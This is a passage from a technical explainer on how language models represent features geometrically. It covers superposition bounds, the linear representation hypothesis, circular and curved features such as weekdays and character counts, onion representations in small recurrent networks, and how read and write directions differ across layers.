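The formula gives about 25,800 dimensions for a million features with ten active at once, an error below 0.5 (enough to tell 0 from 1) and $\delta = 0.01$. That is more than the 16,384 dimensions in the residual stream of a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B. A billion features would need only 43% more dimensions, but doubling the number of active features would need four times as many. The required width therefore depends mostly on how many features are active together and very little on the total number of features.

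The lower bound is harder to prove because the read directions may differ from the write directions. Only the overlap between one feature's read direction and another's write direction must be small, so the write directions can even be close to parallel. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some feature always has $k$ others that shift its reading the same way, so their effects add up. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading doesn't improve the bound beyond constant factors. The ReLU helps much more in the two-feature example, but the average error there is small only because the bad combination is rare, while the bounds cover every combination of $k$ active features.

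A trained network may not need such a guarantee, because positive and negative interference largely cancel in most combinations. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the typical size of the interference as about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for random directions and a random choice of active features, which is about 0.05 with ten active features and 4,096 dimensions. The paper is mainly about computing new features, such as "A and B", from stored ones, but applying its general formula to reading yes-or-no features with a threshold of one half gives roughly $d = 8k \ln m$. The table compares this estimate with Garg and colleagues' construction.

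| Features | Active at once | Dimensions for every combination | Dimensions for random combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10 | 25,800 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 36,800 | 1,700 |
| 1 million | 20 | 103,000 | 2,200 |

The random case is probably too optimistic for language, because features such as "in French" and "mentions Paris" tend to occur together. The estimate is also a limit for large $k$, so it is only rough for ten active features. Still, superposition at the scale that researchers suspect in language models is mathematically possible, even when features are read with simple dot products. These results don't show that training produces such an arrangement in a real model, or how many features a model has.

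### Reasons to expect linearity

Elhage and colleagues offer three reasons why networks would represent features linearly. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template of weights responds more strongly the better the match, so simple computations naturally produce feature values that grow with intensity. Second, a neuron in the following layer can pick out a linear feature with one dot product, whereas a non-linear code would take several layers to decode. Third, when a later layer learns how to respond to a direction, that response applies to every input with a component along it, including combinations of features that never occurred in training, so the network needs fewer training examples.

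These arguments are about convenience, and Elhage and colleagues present the inefficiency of non-linear codes as an intuition. The argument from reading also supports only part of the formula. It gives a reason for features to be readable by dot products, but Garg and colleagues leave open when features could be read this way even though the activation vector is not a sum of write directions.

Mathematical results exist for the last layer, where the design of a language model already supplies part of the linearity. Let $x$ be the final activation vector and $u_y$ the unembedding's weight vector for token $y$. The softmax makes the probability of each token proportional to $e^{x \cdot u_y}$, so

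$$\log \frac{P(\text{king})}{P(\text{queen})} = x \cdot (u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}}).$$

The model's preference for "king" over "queen" is therefore exactly a dot product with a fixed direction. This alone doesn't show that the model has a direction for gender, because $u_{\text{man}} - u_{\text{woman}}$ might point in a very different direction.

Park, Choe and Veitch took up this problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They distinguish three things that people mean by a linear concept: that differences between word pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. To connect these meanings they need a suitable notion of angle, which the model's behaviour does not supply. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*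 (2026) sets out why. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$, and replace

$$u_y \to A(u_y - c), \qquad x \to (A^{T})^{-1}x .$$

Each score $x \cdot u_y$ then becomes $x \cdot u_y - x \cdot c$. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities stay the same, but the angles change. For example, if $A$ doubles the first coordinate, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3 rather than 0.

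Park and colleagues choose the coordinates so that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product, and prove that under it the same direction can be used to measure a concept and to change it. In the last layer of LLaMA 2 7B, they found directions for gender, plural forms, translation and how countries relate to their capitals, but not for how parts relate to wholes.

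The perpendicular directions in these experiments are weaker evidence than they first seem. Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and others showing that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, and that whitening (rescaling a space so that the data spread equally in all directions) can make the directions for unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular too. The proof that the directions for measuring and changing a concept align does not depend on this evidence. However, the construction needs pairs of opposites. Researchers have found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, but it is hard to say what the bridge's opposite would be.

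The meaning of the hypothesis also depends on the choice of coordinates. Applying an invertible matrix to the activations preserves the formula, since it maps sums to sums and directions to directions, but it can change which directions are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a related theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, if several models assign the same probabilities to all texts, a given linear property holds in all of them or in none.

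In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next token, with a softmax and the usual loss function, promotes linear features. Like Park and colleagues, they define the model by its final activation vector and the unembedding, so their proofs cover only the last layer. Earlier layers feed into attention heads and MLP layers, so the equation for "king" and "queen" does not apply to them.

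Yet researchers usually find the clearest linear features in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues list studies of sentiment, political views, truthfulness and refusal in which probes and steering worked best at intermediate layers, such as layer 15 of 28. Most of the non-linear representations in their survey come from last layers. The proofs therefore apply to last layers, where the evidence for linear features is weaker, and nobody has a proven explanation for the strongest evidence, which comes from intermediate layers.

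In 2025, Merullo and colleagues studied relations between a subject and an object in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map from the subject's activation vector to the object's worked well for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations in models that had learned both well, so a model can learn a fact without representing the relation linearly. Researchers don't yet know whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure or only accompanies it.

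## Features that need more than one direction

Some properties have an order that a straight line cannot reproduce. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, but if a network placed the days of the week along a single direction from Monday to Sunday, Monday and Sunday would be the furthest apart. A circle keeps them next to each other, but it requires two directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in language models and tested whether the models use them.

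### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, even though each autoencoder unit has only one direction. Two directions are enough to rebuild every point in a plane, but training penalises an autoencoder for using both at once, so it tends to learn many directions in the same plane, each close to one part of the circle. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. The researchers grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most.

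In GPT-2, three of the groups produced circles, with weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

A plane can also hold two unrelated one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for the difference. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. The feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent,

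$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

as latitude and longitude might be for place names. It is a mixture if the inputs fall into two distinct groups and $b$ is zero throughout one of them. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, because a poodle has a value of zero for "beagle". A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close the activations came. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information (how much one value reveals about the other) between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around some line. On a perfect circle of seven evenly spaced days, no line passes through more than two points, so the mixture index would be about 29%. An irreducible feature should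 have a high separability index and a low mixture index. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a combination of the two, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They could interpret few of the other groups, and they don't know whether their method missed some features or the models have few of them.

### Monday plus three days

A circle makes it easy to add days. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $k$ at

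$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

so that each day is 51.4° further round than the one before. Adding three days is then a rotation by 154.3°. For Monday, at (1, 0), this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.90 \\ 0.43 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the point for Thursday. The same matrix takes Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), to (1, 0), which is Monday again. On a line, Friday plus three days would be 7, and the network would need a further, non-linear step to turn 7 into 0.

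A fixed matrix always adds the same number of days, however, while in a question the number varies. The angle of the rotation must then depend on the input too. Since

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

the network has to multiply values that it computed from the day by values that it computed from the number. Engels and colleagues mention earlier studies of small networks trained only on this type of arithmetic, which found circles and two different algorithms that use them. Finding a circle therefore doesn't settle how a network does the addition.

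Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a network can have a suitable structure without being able to do the task.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the point for the original day to the ideal point for another day and set everything else in the activation vector to its average over all prompts. This left the position on the circle as the only information about the day in that vector. In the early layers of both models, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from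 a prompt about the other day.

After the weekday intervention at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.58 higher than the original answer on average, which makes it about 13 times as probable. With the autoencoder's plane instead of a freshly fitted one, the difference was 2.01. The autoencoder's plane also worked two layers earlier, with a difference of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there. This suggests that the autoencoder found a more stable plane than the fitted map did. When the researchers moved the point to other positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers followed the point's angle. The experiments are good evidence that both models read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add days by rotating it.

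### A character count on a curve

Many documents have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, although it receives text as tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

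When the researchers averaged the residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variance. This accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction, because a probe can track overall progress along the curve while missing all its bends.

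The model uses this six-dimensional space to predict line breaks. Removing it had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters so far. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, in those six dimensions only, changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The bends help the model compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare tokens by dot products, after multiplying each token's vector by a fixed matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices turn the curve for the count relative to a similar curve for the width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If both curves were simple circles, with angle $\theta_i$ for a count of $i$ and $\theta_k$ for a width of $k$, the result would be

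$$\cos(\theta_i + \varepsilon - \theta_k),$$

which is largest when the line is nearly full. The offset $\varepsilon$ is the same for every line, so fixed weights are enough, unlike in the weekday questions. If the count and the width each had only one direction, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. This keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

Fitting 150 counts along a single direction would also require either very long vectors for the high counts or gaps so small that neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

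The researchers came across the curve while studying a large set of directions learned by a model related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these directions respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten directions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks.

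One can therefore describe the same structure as ten features or as one curve. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, but they say the discrete description carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple rotation into many interactions between separate features. The continuous description, however, took the researchers much more time, and it requires a property they already know how to measure, such as a count.

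### More curved features

The weekday circles are less flat than they first appeared. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions instead of two and shows that they rise and fall along the third. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99). The paper also reports loops for colours and dates, but these came from a model that turns a whole text into one vector, so they are weaker evidence about the residual stream.

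Modell and colleagues suggest that curving a feature's representation lets later layers read more from it with dot products. For example, $z$ could represent the year, running from 0 in 1900 to 1 in 1999. If the network stores only $(1, z)$, every dot product rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as the year increases. If it stores the curve $(1, z, z^2)$, the dot product with $(0, 4, -4)$ is $4z - 4z^2$. This is 0 at both ends of the century and 1 in the middle, so it measures how close a year is to 1950.

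They also connect distances on such a curve with distances between the values that it represents. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v .$$

If the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ for two nearby values at distance $d$ have a cosine similarity $u \cdot v$ of about $1 - c\,d^2$, the vectors are about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$ apart. Adding up many such small steps shows that the length of the curve between two values is proportional to the distance between those values. This holds only if cosine similarity depends on distance in the same way everywhere. Modell and colleagues checked this assumption on their three main examples.

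In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these structures manifolds, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents, but admit the name is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In their model of activations, each feature contributes one point from its own manifold, and the activation vector is the sum of these points. The formula with one write direction per feature is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from the origin.

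The shape of a representation matters for steering. On the ideal weekday circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is so close to the centre that it hardly represents any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that interventions must account for the geometry of curved representations, even where a property can be decoded locally. Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. But a straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the circle (its midpoint is at 90% of the radius), so this example alone is weak evidence about whether the curve matters.

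Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoders handle curves. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders often cover a curve with overlapping and redundant units, which make its shape hard to see. They think this may explain why autoencoders trained from different starting points learn different directions, and why steering with a single unit often fails. The two studies used different models and different types of dictionary, so each finding may be right for its own case.

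### Position stored as size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a more radical exception in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, as memory. These networks had to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. All of them learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences correctly on average.

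The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it occurred, and stored its position as the size of the vector. Suppose that the first position has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, and that tokens A and B have perpendicular directions $e_A$ and $e_B$. The sequence A, B, A is then

$$h = e_A + 0.1\,e_B + 0.01\,e_A = 1.01\,e_A + 0.1\,e_B .$$

The largest part is A, so the network outputs A, receives it back as its next input and subtracts $e_A$. B is now the largest part, so the network outputs B next, and then the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each layer only by peeling off the one above. No dot product with $h$ can measure whether the third token is A, because the first token affects the result a hundred times as much.

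To test this explanation, they changed the network's state to try to replace one or more tokens in the stored sequence, then counted how often the network correctly repeated the altered sequence. They compared three hypotheses about where the tokens were stored.

| Numbers in the state | A separate subspace for each position | A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Same directions at different sizes |
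| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks fit only the onion explanation. The larger ones used separate subspaces, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, but the onion intervention also worked on them. Csordás and colleagues suspect the intervention was flexible enough to imitate the larger networks' method, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network stores information the way the intervention assumes.

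The result comes from tiny networks trained on an artificial task. A network can also read the contents of an onion representation only in a fixed order, which would suit few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues think that transformers could learn similar representations, because they also store a lot of information in relatively few dimensions, but they did not test this.

### One-dimensional or linear?

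People have cited all these cases against the linear representation hypothesis, but the cases contradict different parts of it. Olah was responding to the work on weekday circles in the Anthropic update that separated one-dimensionality from the conditions of addition and scaling. A circle can satisfy both conditions if a stronger feature moves the point further from the origin and a change of day changes only its angle. The points then form a cone, and Engels and colleagues saw roughly this shape in GPT-2, where the first principal component measured intensity and the next two showed the circle. They agree with Olah that their features are linear in this sense, and their title uses "one-dimensionally linear" for the claim they reject.

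Olah also explains that probing and steering can work on such features because each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. On the ideal circle, the dot product with Monday's point is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days. A ReLU neuron that takes this dot product and has a bias of −0.8 would respond only to Monday. Someone who looked only for Monday would find a single direction and have no reason to suspect that it was part of a circle.

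Olah prefers to treat the circle as a single multidimensional feature rather than seven ordinary ones because of continuity. For example, "midnight on Tuesday" might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The late version of each day lay closer to the next day on the circle, and the early version lay closer to the previous day. There would be no reason to expect this if the days were seven separate features.

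In the onion representation, each combination of a token and a position adds its own fixed vector to the state, so features combine by addition. But scaling a vector does not strengthen its feature, because multiplying the vector for "A in third place" by 100 gives the vector for "A in first place".

| Case | One direction for the whole feature? | Addition | Scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekday circle | No | Compatible | Compatible |
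| Character count | No | Compatible | Compatible |
| Onion | Yes, but positions share it | Holds | Fails |

We write "compatible" rather than the stronger "holds" because few experiments have directly tested whether curved features add and scale. Bhalla and colleagues' model, for example, requires them to add but not to scale.

### The strong and weak hypotheses

Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, with distinguishing in 2024 between the strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear) and the weak form (some are). Circles refute the strong form if each feature must have a single direction, but not if a feature may have several dimensions as long as it adds and scales. The onion refutes the strong form under either definition, at least for small recurrent networks.

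Smith's own case against the strong form mostly concerns what networks compute, not geometry. He points out that finding many features along directions doesn't show that everything else works the same way. Csordás and colleagues add that most current methods can only find linear structures, so the evidence is one-sided.

Smith also argues that a network may know something without storing it in any particular place, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero prefers a move because of a very long search, no single internal state has to represent the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a search like this inside a language model, so the example shows only that knowledge without an explicit representation is possible. Every feature that a network does represent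 could still lie along a direction, but his argument counts against the more ambitious claim that a complete list of features would explain everything a network does.

Smith separates the strong form from another common assumption, that each direction has one simple meaning. A program that repeats a step might keep a count of the repetitions, which is an important variable but doesn't describe anything in the input. A list of directions can also leave out how they combine. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a large enough autoencoder might learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape, instead of six for the individual colours and shapes. Smith therefore doubts the plan to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one.

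He considers the weak form well supported. Lee and colleagues complain that nobody could refute it, and they also warn that evidence for one feature may not apply to another, even one with the same name. "Gender" can mean the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. Each new language model also has a new activation space to test.

The strong form can become just as hard to refute. Its defenders could count every ray of the weekday circle as a separate feature, or allow any non-linear change of coordinates before looking for directions. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature in one place, which leave less room for such reinterpretation. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, for instance, a single direction does not seem to represent the weekday, but the claim that a plane represents it has passed the tests so far.

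## How later components read a feature, and why they need no label

Later parts of a network read a feature by taking dot products between the activation vector and weights that are fixed after training, whether the feature lies along a line, in a plane or on a curve. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the feature's label.

### Neurons, attention heads and the unembedding

An MLP neuron has a single read direction, its input weights, and a single write direction, its output weights. The two directions can be unrelated. Ferrando and colleagues mention that in 2021 Geva and colleagues compared this arrangement to a memory, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights store what the memory returns for that pattern.

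An attention head reads with three matrices. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector,

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad u_j = W_V x_j ,$$

and every row of these matrices is a read direction. The score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query, determines how much the head copies from token $j$ to token $i$. A softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, writes the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The matrix $W_{OV}$ from earlier is the product $W_O W_V$.

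Suppose one row of $W_Q$ reads "is an adjective" and the matching row of $W_K$ reads "is a noun". If both features have a value of 3, the pair adds 9 to $q_i \cdot k_j$, and if either is zero, it adds nothing. A feature's effect on attention therefore depends on a second feature, often at another token. A head also reads only a small part of the stream. For example, in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream and 128-dimensional value vectors, a feature whose write direction is perpendicular to all 128 rows of $W_V$ has no effect on the head's values.

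The unembedding matrix has one row, or read direction, for each token in the vocabulary. A table names each row by linking it to a piece of text. Swapping "chat" and "chien" in that table would change the words on the screen, but not the scores the model uses to pick a row.

Because all these matrices are fixed, one can work out from the weights alone how much of one head's output a later head can read. Ferrando and colleagues give a measure that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021,

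$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} \rVert\ \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the result is zero, nothing the first head writes can directly affect the second head's values, whatever the text.

### A feature with a value of 4

If a feature has the write direction (1, 0) and a value of 4, its dot product with a neuron's weights of (1, 0) is 4. The neuron adds its bias of −3 and outputs 1.

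If we now turn the write direction by 60 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), and leave the neuron as it is, the dot product falls to 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is below the threshold of 3, so the neuron outputs 0. The neuron stops responding once the turn exceeds about 41 degrees. The activations still contain the information, so a researcher who trains a new probe will find the weights (0.5, 0.87) and read a value of 4 again, provided that no other feature lies along the new direction.

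| Change | Neuron's dot product | Neuron's output | Reading of a new probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Write direction turned by 60° | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Write vector halved | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Write direction and neuron's weights both turned by 60° | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature renamed | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The new probe for the halved vector needs weights twice as large. In a real network, this would also double the effect of any noise and make the probe less accurate.

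The last row of the table gives the argument that labels play no causal role. If Neuronpedia listed a direction for French as "Spanish", none of the model's activations or outputs would change, because the formula for a neuron contains only activations, weights and a bias. A label can make a difference only through people. A researcher might choose a steering vector because of its label, but the same vector with a different label would have the same effect. The word "French" in a prompt does change the activations, but only as part of the input, like any other word.

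The neuron's output is also the same whether the 4 came from French text, the combined interference of several other features, or a vector a researcher added. This is why steering works and why interference can cause errors.

If nothing in the network identifies the feature by name, something else has to bring its writers and readers into line. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* shows how training can do this in a simple model. With one feature of value $f$, a write vector $v$ and a reader $w$, the output is $\hat{y} = f\,(w \cdot v)$. If the correct output is $y$, one step of gradient descent (the usual training method) changes the two vectors by

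$$\Delta v = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,f\,w, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,f\,v ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When the output is too low and $f$ is positive, each vector moves towards the other. With $f = 1$, $y = 1$, $v = (1, 0)$, $w = (0.5, 0.87)$ and a step size of 0.1, one step raises the output from 0.5 to about 0.6. In a language model, the correct output is the next token of the training text, so nobody has to supply the feature's value or its name.

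### Changing every direction at once

The fourth row of the table, in which the write direction and the neuron's weights turn together, is an example of a more general fact. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix. If we multiply everything that the components write by $M$, and every read direction by the transpose of its inverse, then

$$\left((M^{-1})^{T} w\right) \cdot (M x) = w \cdot x .$$

Every dot product stays the same, so every neuron, attention head and token score does too. The same equation makes angles in the last layer a matter of convention, and here it applies to the whole stream. A write direction such as (1, 0) has significance only in relation to the weights that read it.

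In real transformers, normalisation layers restrict the choice of $M$. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual kind, LayerNorm, as two steps that come before each attention or MLP layer. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then rescales the vector to a fixed length, $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ dimensions. (It also multiplies each entry by a learned number, which one can absorb into the next layer's weights.)

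The rescaling is a problem for any $M$ that stretches the space unevenly. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. If $M$ doubles the first coordinate, the vector becomes (6, 4), with length 7.2. Reading the first vector with (1, 0) and the second with (0.5, 0) gives 3 both times. But if a normalisation layer first divides each vector by its length, the readings are 0.6 and 0.42, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would respond only to the first. Rotations don't change lengths, so they avoid this problem.

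Subtracting the average removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation must also keep that direction fixed, unless one moves the subtraction into the components that write. Llama 2 and some other models use RMSNorm, a version without the subtraction. In these models, one can rotate the whole stream freely, but lengths and angles within it affect what the readers receive.

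### Why read and write directions differ

So far, the neuron has read along the feature's own write direction. This works poorly when another feature overlaps with it. Suppose that feature $f$ has the write direction (1, 0) and feature $g$ has (1, 1). The activation vector is then $(f + g,\ g)$, and the two possible readers give

$$(1, 0) \cdot x = f + g, \qquad (1, -1) \cdot x = f .$$

If $f$ is absent and $g$ is 4, a neuron with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −3 outputs 1, falsely indicating that $f$ is present. With weights (1, −1) and the same bias, it outputs 0. It still outputs 1 when $f$ is 4, whatever the value of $g$.

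Garg and colleagues illustrate the same point with features for "cat" and "happy" that have overlapping write directions. The example with $f$ and $g$ is in fact two perpendicular features in different coordinates. The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the write directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the transpose of its inverse turns the matching readers into (1, −1) and (0, 1).

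Avoiding interference in this way amplifies random noise in the activations. The reader (1, −1) has length 1.41, so the noise in its output is 41% larger than with (1, 0). If $g$ had the write direction (1, 0.1), the reader for $f$ would have to be (1, −10), and the noise would be about ten times as large as with (1, 0). When there is noise, the best reader usually allows some interference in order to amplify the noise less.

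Garg and colleagues prove that read and write directions can be almost perpendicular even in a space with room for many features. Their construction gives all write directions one large component in common, and all read directions another. In four dimensions, it looks like this:

| | Write direction | Read direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

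Each read vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's write vector and 0 with the other's, so both readings are exact. Yet each read direction is 84 degrees away from the matching write direction, while the two write directions are only 26 degrees apart. Exact readings at such a wide angle require long vectors. Garg and colleagues also show that if no read or write vector is longer than $\gamma$ and every reading is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the cosine similarity between a feature's read and write directions is at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two directions can be at most about 26 degrees apart. How far apart they are in a real network therefore depends partly on the lengths of its vectors, which training may limit.

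Garg and colleagues say the difference has caused confusion about sparse autoencoders, with researchers asking whether a unit's encoder direction or its decoder direction is the feature's true direction. On their account, the encoder direction is for reading and the decoder direction is for writing, so there is no reason to expect only one of them to be right.

The difference could also help to explain the results for Arabic in *CLaS-Bench*, where a probe's vector recognised the language almost perfectly but steered poorly. A probe looks for a good read direction. If $f$ varies independently of other features, the difference of means gives its write direction. Adding the reader (1, −1) to the activations in the two-feature example has a side effect, because

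$$(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1) .$$

It raises $f$ by 2 but also lowers $g$ by 1. This explanation is compatible with the one that *CLaS-Bench* itself suggested.

### From one layer to the next

Each layer has its own weights, so a feature could change direction between layers without harm if the components that read it in the next layer matched the new direction. But this is unlikely to happen everywhere, because the residual stream carries earlier vectors forward unchanged.

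Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for features that persist across the layers of Gemma 2. They matched units between sparse autoencoders trained separately on each layer, choosing the pairs that minimized the total squared difference between their weights. Another language model compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of the paired units. It rated almost no pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, but the number rose after the tenth layer.

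The low ratings are weak evidence that features change more in early layers, because the method gives every unit a partner even if there is no good match, and it relies on machine-written descriptions. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the early autoencoders, which differ greatly in how many units are active at once.

They also found that activation vectors get longer with depth, and that matching improved when they took this growth into account. The growth affects later components because normalisation rescales the stream before they read it. If the stream doubles in length and nothing adds to a feature, the normalised reading of that feature halves. A component in a late layer then needs larger weights or a lower threshold to read the feature, unless some component writes it again.

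Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced where features in Gemma 2 2B come from by comparing write directions within each layer (*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*). For each autoencoder unit after a layer, they looked for the most similar direction in the stream before the layer and in the layer's attention and MLP outputs. They treat a unit that matches only the earlier stream as carried over, and one that matches only an attention or MLP output as new. If a unit matches both, the layer has probably processed an existing feature. After layer 18, fewer features appeared to be new and more were carried over.

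Laptev and colleagues also tested whether these matches reflect a causal link. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed the matched earlier feature from the activations and checked whether the later unit switched off. Removing the most similar earlier feature worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five most similar.

This is good evidence that similar directions in neighbouring layers often carry the same feature, but weaker evidence about how the network reads them. The residual stream copies its contents forward, so removing a direction before a layer should usually remove it afterwards too. The unit that switched off also belongs to an autoencoder, which learned its read directions in a separate training run, so the network's own neurons may read along different ones.

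### After further training

Training a network on something new can change the components that write a feature without changing those that read it, or the reverse. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* studies networks that learn several tasks in turn. In its main experiment, each task has its own readout, which stops changing once training moves on, while the layers below continue to change. Like the neuron whose feature turned by 60 degrees, an old readout keeps reading along the same direction even if the feature has moved.

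The paper distinguishes two kinds of damage. If a write vector turns or changes length but remains just as distinct from the others, later performance may drop, but retraining the readout can restore it. If the vector becomes harder to distinguish from the others, the paper considers the loss permanent. It measures how distinct a write vector $v_i$ is by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(v_i \cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2},$$

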